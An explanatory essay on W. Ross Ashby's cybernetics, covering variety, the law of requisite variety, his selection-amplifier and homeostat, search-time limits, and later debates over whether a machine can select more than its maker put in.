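# Ashby's intelligence amplifier: can a regulator's power exceed the criterion it selects by?

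## Variety, selection and regulation

William Ross Ashby (1903–1972) was a British psychiatrist and an early figure in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He held hospital and research posts in psychiatry for three decades, and from 1947 to 1959 he directed research at Barnwood House, a private institution in Gloucester. He also built the homeostat, a self-correcting electronic machine designed to model how a brain adapts, according to the Science Museum Group's *Ashby, William Ross 1903*. In 1956 he asked whether people of ordinary ability could build a machine that solves problems too hard for any human.

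In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) argued that a society with problems beyond its understanding could not expect a genius to solve them, because tests of adults had found few people with an IQ above 150 and nobody above 200. He compared this hope to an imagined Roman plan to breed stronger slaves for heavy engineering work. Steam power did far more than breeding could have, letting a workman whose muscles supply a tenth of a horsepower command a thousand. Ashby wanted a device that would do the same for intelligence, taking in a little and giving out a lot.

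To amplify intelligence, Ashby needed a quantity that a device could take in and give out, and he chose selection. He noticed that most puzzles require the solver to pick one element from a set, such as the right number of apples in John's sack from all possible numbers. Examiners score intelligence tests in much the same way, since a child asked to name a common object must pick the proper word from all words. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) concluded that it is "not impossible" that intellectual power is the same thing as power of appropriate selection. Selection can be counted, but its appropriateness is harder to measure, and most of the disagreement over his amplifier is about what makes a selection appropriate.

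### Counting possibilities

The variety of a set is the number of distinguishable elements in it. The string c, b, c, a, c, c, a, b, c, b, b, a has twelve letters and a variety of three. Variety depends partly on the observer. Two semaphore arms with eight positions each make 64 combinations for someone who can tell the arms apart, but only 36 for a distant observer who cannot.

Ashby also expressed variety as a logarithm to base 2, measured in bits. A set of two elements has one bit of variety, a set of four has two, and every further doubling adds one more. A pack of 52 cards has log₂ 52 = 5.7 bits. Five yes-or-no questions can single out one card from 32 and six can single out one from 64, so finding a card in the full pack can take six. Logarithms are useful because varieties that are multiplied as counts can be added as bits. In one of Ashby's exercises, a farmer can distinguish eight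 breeds of chick but cannot sex them (3 bits), while his wife can sex them but knows nothing of breeds (1 bit). Together they can sort chicks into sixteen classes (4 bits).

Selection is a reduction in variety. Narrowing a pack of 52 cards to a single suit selects 2 bits. Selecting 3 more bits leaves 0.7 bits to go before only one card remains. Different people, or a person and a machine, may carry out the stages, but the total selection can never exceed the sum of what each stage contributes, a limit Ashby called absolute.

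In Ashby's example of buying a car, the dealers' stock is the generator, or source of possibilities, and the buyer's tests are the criterion for accepting them. The car must cost less than £1,000 and carry five people. If two cars pass, the buyer may toss a coin, which provides one bit of selection, the same amount an expert mechanic would provide by choosing between them. Bits measure how much a selector excludes, regardless of the merits of what it excludes. Whether the buyer gets a good car depends on both the criterion and the dealers' stock.

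Ashby thought generators of ideas were easy to come by. A kaleidoscope or a noisy vacuum tube will produce new ideas "in profusion", he wrote, if somebody supplies a way of interpreting the output. He admired a genius for selecting ideas rather than for generating them.

### A regulator as a table

A regulator is anything that keeps chosen variables within limits despite disturbances. A thermostatic water bath, for example, holds its temperature between 36° and 37°C when draughts, sunshine and cold flasks disturb it. Ashby imagined a buyer who tests two such baths for a day and compares their temperature records. The better bath is the one where the buyer can't work out from the record what happened outside it. A good regulator stops variety in the disturbances from causing variety in the variables it regulates.

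To find out how far this can go, Ashby set up a game between a player D, who supplies disturbances, and a player R, who regulates. D picks a row of the table below. R sees the row and picks a column, and the letter where they cross is the outcome.

| D's move | R replies α | R replies β | R replies γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

Suppose R's target is *a*. If R answers 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ, the outcome is *a* whatever D does. R could also force *b* by answering 1, 2 and 3 with α, γ and β, or *c* by answering them with γ, β and α.

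Without column γ, R can still answer 1 with β and 2 with α, but against 3 it can get only *c* or *b*, so two different outcomes will occur over a run of games. If β is removed too, R has to play α every time, so all three outcomes occur and D alone decides which one occurs in each game.

The general rule holds for any table in which no outcome appears twice in the same column. Let there be *m* rows and *n* columns, and suppose R wants as few different outcomes as possible. R settles on some outcome in the first row. To get that outcome again in the second row R must change column, because the column already used cannot contain it a second time. After *n* rows R has no fresh column left, and the next row brings in a new outcome. One outcome can therefore cover at most *n* rows, and *m* rows need at least *m*/*n* outcomes. In Ashby's larger example R has three responses to nine disturbances,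 so at least three outcomes get through. In bits the division becomes a subtraction:

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

By the law of requisite variety, nine disturbances and three responses leave at least 3.2 − 1.6 = 1.6 bits of variety, which is the variety of three outcomes. A press photographer who wants even negatives from twenty subjects that differ in light and distance needs a camera with at least twenty settings.

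The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, calls the law "a very simple theorem of information theory", though one with profound consequences. Ashby pointed out that no experiment could refute it, because it is a statement about how a rectangular table can be filled in. An experiment can, however, show that a particular situation does not fit the table. Ashby gave a case with five disturbances and four responses in which one column yields *a* against four of the five disturbances. R can then force *a* every time with two responses, fewer than the simple law would demand, because the environment itself absorbs much of the disturbance. His fuller version of the law allows for this by subtracting a further term for the repeated outcomes.

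That table also shows that having many responses does not guarantee success. No cell contains *c*, so a regulator with *c* as its target loses every game, and a fifth or sixth response would help only if it led to *c*. The short paraphrase in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, that more available actions mean more disturbances compensated, is therefore slightly too strong. Ashby's law sets a lower limit on the variety that gets through, but does not guarantee that any regulator will reach that limit.

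The information a regulator receives limits it too. R could reply correctly only because R saw D's move. In an exercise of Ashby's, a general faces ten divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. The general has ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day at 2 bits a letter. Their total is 576,000 bits a day, far less than the divisions' ten million, so complete regulation is impossible however brilliant the general is. Ashby made the same point about dictators. By the law, he wrote, Hitler's power to regulate Germany was "just 1 man-power", although people called his control total. Ashby added that this still had to be tested, and that the claim's main merit was its exactness.

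A regulator that is too small for its task can work to a lower standard or increase its capacity. The disturbances may also have less variety than they seemed to, because they repeat or move together. If they repeat, the regulator can build another regulator to deal with them.

### Two senses of "exceed"

Building a regulator means selecting one from the possible regulators. In the three-by-three game, a plan for R assigns one reply to each of three disturbances, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible plans, exactly one of which forces *a* every time. A maker who picks that plan makes a single selection of log₂ 27, or about 4.8 bits. A regulator following the plan then selects one of three replies in every game, or about 1.6 bits a game. After three games the regulator has selected as much in total as its maker, and after the fourth it has selected more.

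Ashby made the same point with a thermostat. He supposed that making one takes 1,000 bits of selection, and that it then corrects the temperature a hundred times a day for a year, by one bit each time, for a total of 36,500 bits. The figures are made up, and nobody has measured the bits that go into a real thermostat, but the total will exceed the bits used to make it if the disturbance recurs often enough. So if the title question asks whether a regulator can select more bits than its maker did, the answer is yes by Ashby's way of counting. This is the principle of his selection-amplifier, in which a person's small selection sets up a mechanism that makes a larger one.

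The question can also be whether a regulator can serve an aim that its criterion does not contain, and extra bits do not settle this. Ashby added a controller, C, to his game. C names the target and R must obey. Because R can force *a*, *b* or *c* with equal ease, C gains complete control of the outcome. A more skilful R delivers C's letter more reliably, but R's skill has no bearing on which letter C ought to have named.

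The gap matters more in the kind of problem Ashby had in mind for his machine. He suggested that people might ask it for a stable organization of society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten crimes of violence a week, and a minimum family income above £500 a year. The machine would then search an enormous range of possible organizations. Suppose it finds one that meets all three conditions and forbids anybody to change jobs. The people who wrote the conditions may be appalled, but the machine would not reject this organization because none of the conditions covers the freedom to change jobs. Although it has done far more selection than they did, it has missed something they wanted because they left it out of the criterion.

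A similar distinction separates the values of the person who writes the conditions from that person's judgment. Values are a final criterion, used to judge other standards, and there is no further result to test them against. Judgment is skill in telling which options meet that criterion. If a car buyer who puts her children's safety first learns to read crash-test results, she will choose better cars by the same values because her judgment has improved. If she comes to care more about the air that other people's children breathe, her values have changed, and crash tests can't show whether they changed for the better.

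## How Ashby's selection-amplifier works

In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby used the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 to show how easily a random source produces right answers. The equation has thirteen symbols. If each could have been any of fifty letters and signs, there are 50¹³ possible strings, or about 2⁷³, so 73 binary digits are enough to spell out the equation. A gas molecule turns left or right after each collision, and an observer could read those turns as binary digits. Ashby calculated that the molecules in one cubic centimetre of air spell out the equation more than a hundred thousand times a second.

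If the random motion of air molecules were read as a code, it would spell out cos²x + sin²x = 2 as often as cos²x + sin²x = 1, which is why nobody learns trigonometry from the air. Ashby compared the air to a child who doodles false equations as readily as true ones. As the child learns mathematics, he stops writing the false ones and so writes less. Ashby therefore proposed a machine that would pass the output of a random source through a selecting device.

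### Selecting in two stages

Ashby expected critics to object that a machine can select only what its designer made it select, and so can do no more than the designer. He replied with the example of a stoker. A medieval engineer who understood levers and pulleys would have said that no machine can give out more work than a man puts in, yet a stoker with a shovel keeps every wheel in a factory turning. Energy is conserved both when he lifts the coal and when the coal burns, but these are separate amounts of energy, and the second can be far larger than the first. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby called the extra "supplementation", meaning whatever an amplifier draws from a source other than its user. All of a crane driver's effort, for example, goes into moving the controls, not lifting the load.

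Selection can also happen in two stages. A gardener who chooses a sieve of a certain mesh determines which stones will come out of the soil without choosing each stone himself. Company directors can appoint one personnel manager, who then makes hundreds of appointments.

Ashby quantified this with the example of a telephone call. He needs a plumber and knows of two, Brown and Green. Deciding on Green is a 1-bit selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of log₂ 50,000 = 15.6 bits. Both selected Green, but the secretary selected him from a much larger set. The ratio between the two selections depends on where the counting starts, since a man who had never heard of either plumber would need more than one bit of selection before he could give his secretary a name.

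*An Introduction to Cybernetics* gives three further cases, about regulation. In the simplest, the mains voltage fluctuates hundreds of times a second and threatens a piece of apparatus. The owner can't correct it by hand, but he has a manufacturer's catalogue of three items: a television set, a mains stabiliser and a frequency changer. Picking the stabiliser takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. If the voltage needs a one-bit correction a hundred times a second, the stabiliser will make more than three billion bits of corrections in a year. Ashby conceded that the owner's dependence on the manufacturer is blatant here and put the case at one end of a scale, but he thought the dependence no more blatant than a crane driver's on a power supply.

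The thermostat described earlier is a more ordinary case. Building it takes 1,000 bits of selection, which its corrections match after ten days. In a year it makes 36,500 bits of corrections, an amplification of about 36 times. The owner could make these corrections himself, and builds the thermostat only because making them by hand is inconvenient. For an experiment that lasted one afternoon, building it would waste selection. Ashby noted that a practical man weighs the work of building a machine against the work of doing the job himself.

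In the last case, twenty men have to keep two thousand rooms at a constant temperature and humidity, so each man has a hundred rooms. If every room needs an adjustment every ten minutes, each man has six seconds per room, including the walk. If the rooms have air-conditioners that need a visit once a month, a man working as a mechanic has three or four visits to make a day. These rates are only illustrative, since Ashby gave none, but he said that someone could measure the quantities and show whether amplification had occurred.

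He also explained where the extra regulation comes from. Some comes from the people who designed and manufactured the air-conditioners. The rest comes from the rooms, because the air acts directly on each conditioner. The twenty mechanics therefore don't need to track the state of two thousand rooms minute by minute, which they couldn't do anyway. Ashby added that a doctor who keeps the mechanics healthy could claim to be regulating the rooms at a third level.

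### Selection by equilibrium

In those three cases somebody already knows what kind of machine will do the job. Ashby wanted a machine that could find an answer nobody knew. His design couples two systems. X is the system where the solution has to appear, such as an economy, and S is the machine attached to it. Channel G carries a signal from X to S, and channel U lets S act on X.

The designer chooses the condition X should meet and arranges G so that the signal is "good" when X meets it and "bad" when it does not. The designer also builds S to stay as it is on a "good" signal and always change on a "bad" one. Whenever S changes, it disturbs X through U. The combined system is at rest only when both X and S are at rest. Since S cannot rest while the signal is "bad", the combined system can rest only where X meets the condition. Ashby described S as having a power of veto over the resting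 states of X, though S vetoes a state only by continuing to change.

Selection in this design happens in two stages. The designer makes the first selection by building S and G. The machine makes the second, possibly much larger, by moving X out of one unsuitable state after another until it reaches a suitable one. To meet the possible objection that all the variety reaching X comes from S, and therefore from the designer, Ashby connected S to a random source, such as a noisy vacuum tube. S lets the noise through to X while the signal is "bad" and blocks it when the signal is "good".

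Ashby thought the analogy with engines was very close. An engineer who wants to raise ore to the top of a mine-shaft takes a process that runs by itself, from low entropy to high, and couples it to the ore so that the ore must rise as the process runs. The builder of an intelligence amplifier likewise takes a system that tends towards equilibrium, couples "not at equilibrium" to "unsolved" and "at equilibrium" to "solved", and then lets the system run.

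### The theorem

Ashby proved that the design works, in a limited sense, and his proof is short. Time advances in steps. Let *x* be the present state of X, let *s* be the present setting of S, and let *g*(*x*) be the result of the test, either good or bad. At each step two things happen:

- X moves from *x* to a state *F*(*x*, *s*), which may be the same state again.
- S keeps the setting *s* if *g*(*x*) is good. If *g*(*x*) is bad, S moves to a different setting, which the random source helps to determine.

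The theorem is that if the pair (*x*, *s*) settles at some (*x*\*, *s*\*), then *g*(*x*\*) is good. If *g*(*x*\*) were bad, S would move to a different setting at the next step, so the pair would not have settled.

The theorem as printed requires only that the states of X reach a limit, but the proof also needs S to settle. Suppose a thermostat of this kind is attached to a cold room whose heater is unplugged. The room settles at 10°C, while the thermostat keeps trying new settings forever, none of which has any effect. X, the room, has reached a limit, but it fails the test.

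Even the corrected form is conditional, and its condition may not be met. X may have no state that passes the test, or none that any setting of S can produce. X may also cycle without ever coming to rest, a possibility that Ashby expressly set aside when he introduced the idea of a veto. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* he also considered a machine that gets trapped among unsuitable states. He wrote that the designer can make this risk as small as desired by giving S plenty of settings and a chance of getting from any one of them to any other. He compared the method to a golfer wandering about in search of a lost ball and stopping when he finds it. This works because the golfer knows that the ball is somewhere in the area. Ashby preferred to call such a search "hunt and stick" rather than "trial and error", since the important part is the success at the end.

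The theorem also guarantees nothing about *x*\* except that it passes the test *g*. If a thousand states would pass, the machine stops at the first one where it can rest, which may be the worst of them by any standard the designer forgot to build into G. Ashby's machine could therefore return a society with low unemployment and no freedom to change jobs. A bigger or faster S may reach a resting state sooner, but the guarantee stays the same.

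### The homeostat

Ashby had already built a machine that works this way, the homeostat. It has four needles, each in a unit that acts electrically on the other three, and the wanted condition is that all four needles stay steady at the centre. When they don't, a relay sets four switches moving. Each switch has 25 positions, and each position carries a resistor whose value Ashby took from a table of random numbers. This gives 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations, which the 1956 paper rounds to "about 300,000". A bystander can rewire the connections between the units in any way he likes, and the homeostat then runs through combinations until the needles stay at the centre, without anyone having worked out beforehand which combination will do it.

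In practice the search was often short. *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) shows a record in which the machine succeeded on its fourth try. The switches moved only once every two or three seconds, so trying every combination would have taken about eleven days. Ashby could not simply speed them up, because it takes time to tell whether a combination is good. If the delay is too short, the machine abandons a combination that works, and if it is too long, a bad one may do serious damage.

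*Design for a Brain* describes other weaknesses of the machine. Ashby imagined connecting the homeostat to a spring that would wrench its magnets away from the centre whenever the homeostat passed through one state. The machine would do nothing to avoid that state, because it gets no warning before the spring goes off. It also loses its adaptation to one environment when it adapts to another, so it has to start again from nothing when the first one returns.

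The homeostat was not an amplifier either, by Ashby's own count. One complete search selects at most one combination from 390,625, or 18.6 bits, and fewer bits if several combinations would work. That has to be compared with all the selection that went into designing and building the machine. Ashby (1951), in *Volume 15 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal*, noted that its amplification factor was less than one and that he was the first to point this out. So the homeostat is good evidence that selection by equilibrium can find settings its designer did not foresee, but not that a machine of this sort has selected more than went into making it.

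### How long the search takes

Ashby devoted the second half of his 1956 paper to the objection that the search might never end. In *Design for a Brain* he had calculated how long a machine would take to find one setting that suits several environments at once, if a tenth of all settings suit each environment. A machine that takes a second on average to suit one environment would take a minute and a half to suit three, and more than three billion centuries to suit twenty. Ashby admitted in that book that his principle "guarantees much less than it seems to".

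The 1956 paper makes the calculation more general. Suppose an answer has *n* components, such as the right ratio of coal to oil production or the right level of investment in heavy industry, each with *k* possible values. There are then *kⁿ* combinations to test, which grows exponentially with *n*. Ashby's example has a thousand components with a hundred values each, which makes 100¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, combinations. Testing one a second would take about 3 × 10¹⁹⁹² years. Even a machine that tested a million every microsecond would take about 3 × 10¹⁹⁸⁰ years.

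This is the upper bound on the time. To find a lower bound, Ashby imagined one agent picking up objects while another calls out "reject" or "accept". When the objects come one at a time, nearly every call is "reject", so each call carries very little information. A call carries the most information when each question divides the remaining possibilities in half, so that "accept" and "reject" are equally likely. The number of questions is then about log₂ of the number of possibilities. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby used this method to look for one particular atom in the visible universe, which he took to contain about 10⁷³ atoms. Testing the atoms one at a time is hopeless at any speed, but halving the possibilities once a second would find the right atom in just over four minutes.

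In the case between the two bounds, the machine can settle each component separately, so it needs at most 100 tests for each of the thousand components. The times for Ashby's example are as follows.

| How the machine searches | Tests needed, at most | Time at one test a second |
|---|---|---|
| Tests every combination | 10²⁰⁰⁰ | about 3 × 10¹⁹⁹² years |
| Tests one component at a time | 100,000 | about 28 hours |
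| Halves the possibilities each time | 6,644 | under 2 hours |

The faster methods need a more informative criterion as well as a cleverer procedure. To work one component at a time, the machine needs a test that shows whether the coal-to-oil ratio is right before the other 999 components are set. To work by halving, it needs a test that shows whether the answer lies in a given half of all the possibilities. A designer who can recognise a complete solution but can't judge a partial one can use only the method in the first row of the table.

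### Ways to shorten the search

Ashby offered several reasons to think that real problems would fall well below the upper bound. One is that the machine can search a model of the world, which may be much quicker than searching the world itself. The astronomers Le Verrier and Adams found Neptune in a few months with pencil and paper, when a search by telescope might have taken a lifetime. The method saves time if moving the problem into the model, searching there and translating the answer back is quicker than a direct search. But a faster model only divides the search time by a fixed number. The machine that made a million tests every microsecond was already a very fast model, and it made no practical difference to the thousand-component problem.

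Constraints do more, because they remove possibilities. Four separate chair legs could move in 24 independent ways, but joined in a chair they can move in only 6. Similarly, an equation that holds between the components can let the machine work out one of them from the rest. Each such equation divides Ashby's 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations by a hundred. A hundred equations would still leave 100⁹⁰⁰ combinations, so these constraints make the search feasible only if they determine nearly all of the components.

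Ashby's own chess example shows how much a constraint can shrink a search. He imagined ten men on each side with about six moves apiece, and asked how long a machine testing a million possibilities a second would take to find the best next two moves for each player. He multiplied the six moves of all ten men together at every turn, which gave nearly a billion billion years. But a player moves only one man at a time, so each turn has about sixty options, and four turns have 60⁴, or 13 million, possible sequences. The same machine would get through them in 13 seconds. Ashby did call his estimate very crude, and an upper bound.

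Continuity also makes selection easier. When a small change to an aircraft makes a small change in its strength or lightness, the designer can move steadily towards the best design without testing every possible one. Where small changes have abrupt effects, as they do near the speed of sound, the search takes more work. Ashby thought chess was a misleading test for a mechanical brain because moving a rook by one square can abruptly change the value of a position, and natural systems seldom behave like that. He also thought Darwinian evolution would have been far slower in a world with less continuity.

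Experience with similar problems also helps, though the gain in Ashby's example is modest. If 40 of 144 squares are acceptable and scattered at random, a searcher needs about 3.6 tries to find one. If they instead form a checkered pattern in certain quarters of the board, a searcher who knows this needs about 2.4.

Separating the components shortens the search most, as a calculation in *Design for a Brain* shows. Take a thousand variables, each with an even chance of becoming stable in any given second. If all of them must become stable in the same second, the wait is about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, or 3 × 10²⁹³ years. If they can become stable one after another, and each then stays stable, the wait is about 2,000 seconds, or 33 minutes. If all of them work at once and independently, the last will be stable after about eleven seconds. (The book prints eight minutes and half a second for the two shorter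 times, apparently because Ashby multiplied by the probability where his formulas divide by it. The difference doesn't affect the conclusion.) Similarly, Battle (2014), in *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, put a simulated homeostat inside a simulated robot and found that it took longer to reach equilibrium with more units and less time with fewer connections between them.

So the practical question is how far real problems can be divided into separate parts. Ashby called a system "reducible" when one part of it is unaffected by another, which he observed we usually take for granted. Turning a page does not make the lights change or the table move. He expected societies and economies to be reducible too, because he thought many of their variables stay constant for long periods and can be ignored during that time. His supporting evidence came from switching networks. The mathematician Claude Shannon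 had calculated how many elements each relay in a network would need to operate if the network had to perform every possible function. The number was absurdly high, but the functions engineers actually want are much simpler.

This is encouraging about relays, but it does not show that an economy is reducible, and Ashby admitted that nobody had explored the question adequately. His own examples give some reason for doubt. A country that invests more in heavy industry will probably need more coal, which changes the best ratio of coal to oil, and more skilled workers, which changes the best difference between skilled and unskilled wages. A machine that set these quantities one at a time would have to keep revisiting the ones it had already set. Ashby claimed only that the exponential bound was not enough by itself to discredit his method.

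## The view that a machine selects only what its maker put in

Under Ashby's theorem, his machine can stop only at a state that passes the test. A critic can accept this and still deny that the machine has amplified anything, since somebody had to build it and choose the test. At the 1952 Macy conference, one of a series of meetings that helped found cybernetics, the engineer Julian Bigelow objected that random motion adds no information. If he was right, the noisy vacuum tube in Ashby's design can't be the source of any good answers.

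Arthur Samuel, an early programmer of game-playing machines, defended a similar view in *Science* in 1960. He was replying to the mathematician Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), which rejected the idea that a machine can give out only what people put into it. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (reprinted in Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He held that any intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer wrote. The second category is very wide, since on this account a programmer who tells a machine to win at checkers has intended every good move it finds, including moves he would never have thought of.

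Wiener had once been closer to this position. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, quoted him as writing in 1952 that the dangers of machines came from our own stupidities and shortcomings, not from any independent will in the machine. Samuel still thought that Wiener's later fears were largely unjustified, but he was judging how much harm computers had done, which doesn't settle where a machine's selections come from.

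Ashby conceded much to this view. He held that selections made in stages can never total more than the sum of the stages. He also wrote that the law of requisite variety, like the conservation of energy, rules out "any direct and simple magnification" of regulation. In a later paper, *What is an intelligent machine?*, he held that people and computers alike can select better than chance only by receiving and processing information.

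Together, these points make a strong argument that nothing has been amplified. Good selections have to come from somewhere. Noise can't supply them, and the machine only follows its rules, so they must have come from whoever wrote the rules. Ashby accepted every step except the last, because he denied that the maker and the noise were the only possible sources.

### The crane's designer and the crane's user

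Ashby's answer was supplementation, what an amplifier adds from a source other than its user. He noted that few amplifiers magnify their input directly, as a film projector's lens does. Most use the input to control a flow from a larger reservoir. He compared the basic amplifier to a boy whose father does all his heavy lifting.

A crane's designer and the man who unloads ships with it therefore see it differently. The designer knows that it gives out no more power than it takes in, and that its operator depends on coal or oil. The man unloading ships knows that without it the work would be slow and he could never get a locomotive out of the hold. Ashby thought both were right. He advised the designer of an intelligence amplifier to remember that it only supplements, and its user to forget this and think of himself as a workman with power tools.

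The advice to forget the source is safer with cranes than with selection. A unit of energy from coal lifts a load as well as a unit from the operator's arm, so the operator needn't care which he uses. A bit of selection from a tossed coin excludes as many cars as a bit from an expert mechanic, but not the same ones. Someone who uses a selection-amplifier therefore needs to know where the extra selection comes from, because the source affects which option he gets.

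Ashby's best example of supplementation is the growth of a brain. Genes can specify only a limited amount of regulation. In a simple animal they directly specify the responses it uses all its life. In a mammal they build a few basic regulators, which then shape the cerebral cortex as the animal learns. The adult can therefore regulate far more than the genes could have specified in detail. Ashby said the difference comes from random sources and the environment. A London taxi driver, for example, learns the city's street plan from the streets, not from his genes.

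In the introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, the editors apply the same reasoning to machines. They count the person who designed a machine and the environment that sends it information together as its true designer. This keeps the principle that nothing comes from nothing, but makes the maker one of several contributors.

### Counting the bits

An example shows how much each contributor supplies. Suppose a chemist has 50,000 compounds, exactly one of which stops a certain bacterium from growing. She builds a machine that picks compounds at random, adds each one to a dish of the bacteria, and stops at the first dish that stays clear. Finding the compound takes 15.6 bits of selection, as much as finding Green's number in the telephone directory.

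Ashby suggested measuring a designer's contribution by imagining that the designer gives all the instructions by telephone, and counting the information that must pass down the line. If the machine can carry out eight procedures, the chemist needs 3 bits to ask for the one that looks for a clear dish. If she had known that the answer was compound 31,207, she would have needed 15.6 bits to say so, and the machine would have selected only what she told it. The view that a machine selects only what its maker put in would then be exactly right. But she didn't know the answer, and if her stock doubled to 100,000 compounds, with one that worked, her instruction would still be 3 bits while the machine's selection would rise to 16.6 bits.

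The random source supplies 15.6 bits of variety per draw, because any of the 50,000 compounds may come up. If the source can repeat compounds, the machine will need 50,000 draws on average, or about 780,000 bits, and it keeps only the last draw. None of this variety helps to pick out the right compound. A machine that relied on the source alone would be right only by chance, one time in 50,000, so Bigelow's objection is correct about the source.

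The source doesn't have to be random. Counting from 1 to 50,000 would also work, and take only about 25,000 tests on average. Ashby said that by "random" he meant only that a source was uncorrelated with the system under study. The digits of π are determined, yet a thousand of them might serve as random numbers for an experiment on plots of land. Yesterday's price of a gold share might serve for an experiment on a rat in a maze, but not for one on the economy.

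The selection comes from the dishes. Suppose the machine works through the compounds in order. The first cloudy dish rules out one compound in 50,000, which is worth about 0.00003 bits. After 25,000 cloudy dishes the machine has ruled out half the compounds, and those results have together supplied one bit. If the next dish stays clear, that result supplies the remaining 14.6 bits. The total is 15.6 bits wherever the right compound falls in the order.

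| Contributor | What it contributes | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Chemist | One procedure out of eight | 3 bits |
| Random source | Compounds to test | None |
| Bacteria | Growth or no growth in each dish | 15.6 bits |

Ashby's limit holds here. Choosing one of the 8 × 50,000 = 400,000 possible combinations of a procedure and a compound takes 18.6 bits, which is the sum of the two selections. The machine selected no more than its total input allowed, but far more than the chemist put in. No other person supplied the remaining bits, because nobody knew which compound would work until the bacteria failed to grow.

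Samuel's view fits some machines better than this one. A program that prints the 5,000th prime number takes no input, and its answer, 48,611, follows from its instructions and the rules of arithmetic. In that sense the programmer put the answer in, though he may not have known what it was and wrote the program to find out. Counting bits doesn't capture this kind of help, because once the program is fixed, only one output is possible and there is nothing left to select, however many years the calculation would have taken by hand.

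### How much a controller's information can buy

In the chemist's example each possibility was equally likely. For systems whose states have unequal chances, the usual measure is entropy, which is also counted in bits. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47, because its result is easier to predict. In 2000 Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much entropy a controller can remove from a system. They compared a controller that acts without looking at the system with one that looks first:

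entropy removed after looking ≤ most entropy removable without looking + information gained by looking

A coin under a cup is equally likely to be heads or tails, and a person can either leave it alone or turn it over. Someone who can't see the coin can't change those odds with either action. Someone who looks gains one bit and can make the coin end up heads every time. If the observer misreads the coin one time in ten, looking gives 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The coin then ends up tails one time in ten, so 0.47 bits of entropy remain and the observer has removed 0.53, as much as the limit allows.

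The proof starts from the fact that observing a system narrows down the states it may be in. Once the controller chooses an action, it can remove no more entropy than the best action could remove from the most favourable starting position. Its only additional gain is the narrowing, which is the information it got by observing.

Touchette and Lloyd set out the conditions for the limit more fully in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. The set of available actions must be fixed. The entropy the controller can remove without observing must be the maximum over all possible starting distributions, not just the one it faces, because an observation may leave it facing a distribution on which some action works unusually well. The theorem covers a single step by a controller without memory, and Touchette and Lloyd warned that it can't simply be carried over to continuous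 time. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that Delvenne and Sandberg have since extended the argument to more general, convex cost functions.

A controller doesn't always need to look. A third action that puts the coin heads up whatever its present state would remove the full bit of uncertainty from a fair coin without any information about it. In a chaotic system, by contrast, every available action may increase the uncertainty. If each action doubles the range in which the system might be, the controller has to gain at least one bit at every step to stop the range from growing.

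Touchette and Lloyd's inequality contains no term for the controller's maker, so their description of feedback control as essentially a zero-sum game does not support Samuel's view. The maker affects the result through the set of actions and the rule that connects observations to actions, but the information comes from the system being observed. A thermostat, for example, can keep getting information about the water from the water for years after its maker has died.

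The theorem also doesn't account for whether the result is good. A coin that always ends up tails has as little entropy as one that always ends up heads. Touchette and Lloyd stated that reducing entropy is necessary but not sufficient for control.

### When one bit unlocks many

On the online forum LessWrong, John Wentworth conjectured that observing some number of bits could increase a system's power by at most the same number of bits. His measure of power, which he called bits of optimization, was different from Touchette and Lloyd's. It is how much an onlooker could learn about a system's randomly chosen goal by seeing only the outcome of its actions. A system that can reach many different goals scores highly, and one that produces the same outcome whatever its goal scores zero.

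The conjecture is false. In *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, dr s (2023) reported that one observed bit can unlock "arbitrarily many" bits of optimization. In the counterexample, a relay chooses 0 or 1 at random and forwards a million-bit message only if the sender starts with the same digit. Otherwise it transmits a blank. A sender who can see the relay's digit gets all million bits through every time, while one who has to guess gets half a million through on average. Seeing one bit therefore gains the sender half a million bits on average, and a longer message would increase the gain. If the relay chose fifty random digits instead of one, a sender who had to guess them would get about a billionth of a bit through on average.

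This doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd, because their bound is about making outcomes predictable, while Wentworth's question was about making them follow a goal. A sender who always guesses wrong produces a blank every time, an outcome that is perfectly predictable, and so has no entropy, but is useless to the sender.

The relay also does not create a million bits out of one. The sender already had the message, and somebody had built a relay that could carry it. The observed digit only connected them, much as a crane driver's small movement of a lever connects the engine to the load. Wentworth's question established that the amount of this sort of power a bit provides is not fixed, but depends on how the rest of the world is arranged. Where nothing resembling a lock already exists, one bit may provide very little.

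### Paying for a good search

William Dembski and Robert Marks, proponents of intelligent design, applied the objection to the choice of search. They claimed that choosing a good search takes at least as much information as the search contributes. The chemist's compounds can illustrate the arithmetic behind this kind of claim. Suppose she has time to test only one, and a random pick succeeds once in 50,000 times. Suppose also that the chance of success, averaged over all possible rules for deciding which compound to test, is 1 in 50,000. At most one rule in 25,000 can then have an even chance or better, because otherwise the average would be higher. Picking out one of these good rules takes at least log₂ 25,000 = 14.6 bits, and going from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 2 is an improvement of 14.6 bits, so she has no net gain.

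Mathematicians who have replied to arguments of this type generally accept the arithmetic but dispute the averaging. A real chemist doesn't draw her rule blindly from all possible rules. She would probably begin with compounds that resemble known antibiotics, because similar molecules often have similar effects. This regularity makes some rules far better than others. Dembski and Marks can ask why the world is regular, but that is a question about physics. Neither the chemist nor her machine had to select the regularity, so its origin doesn't limit what they can find.

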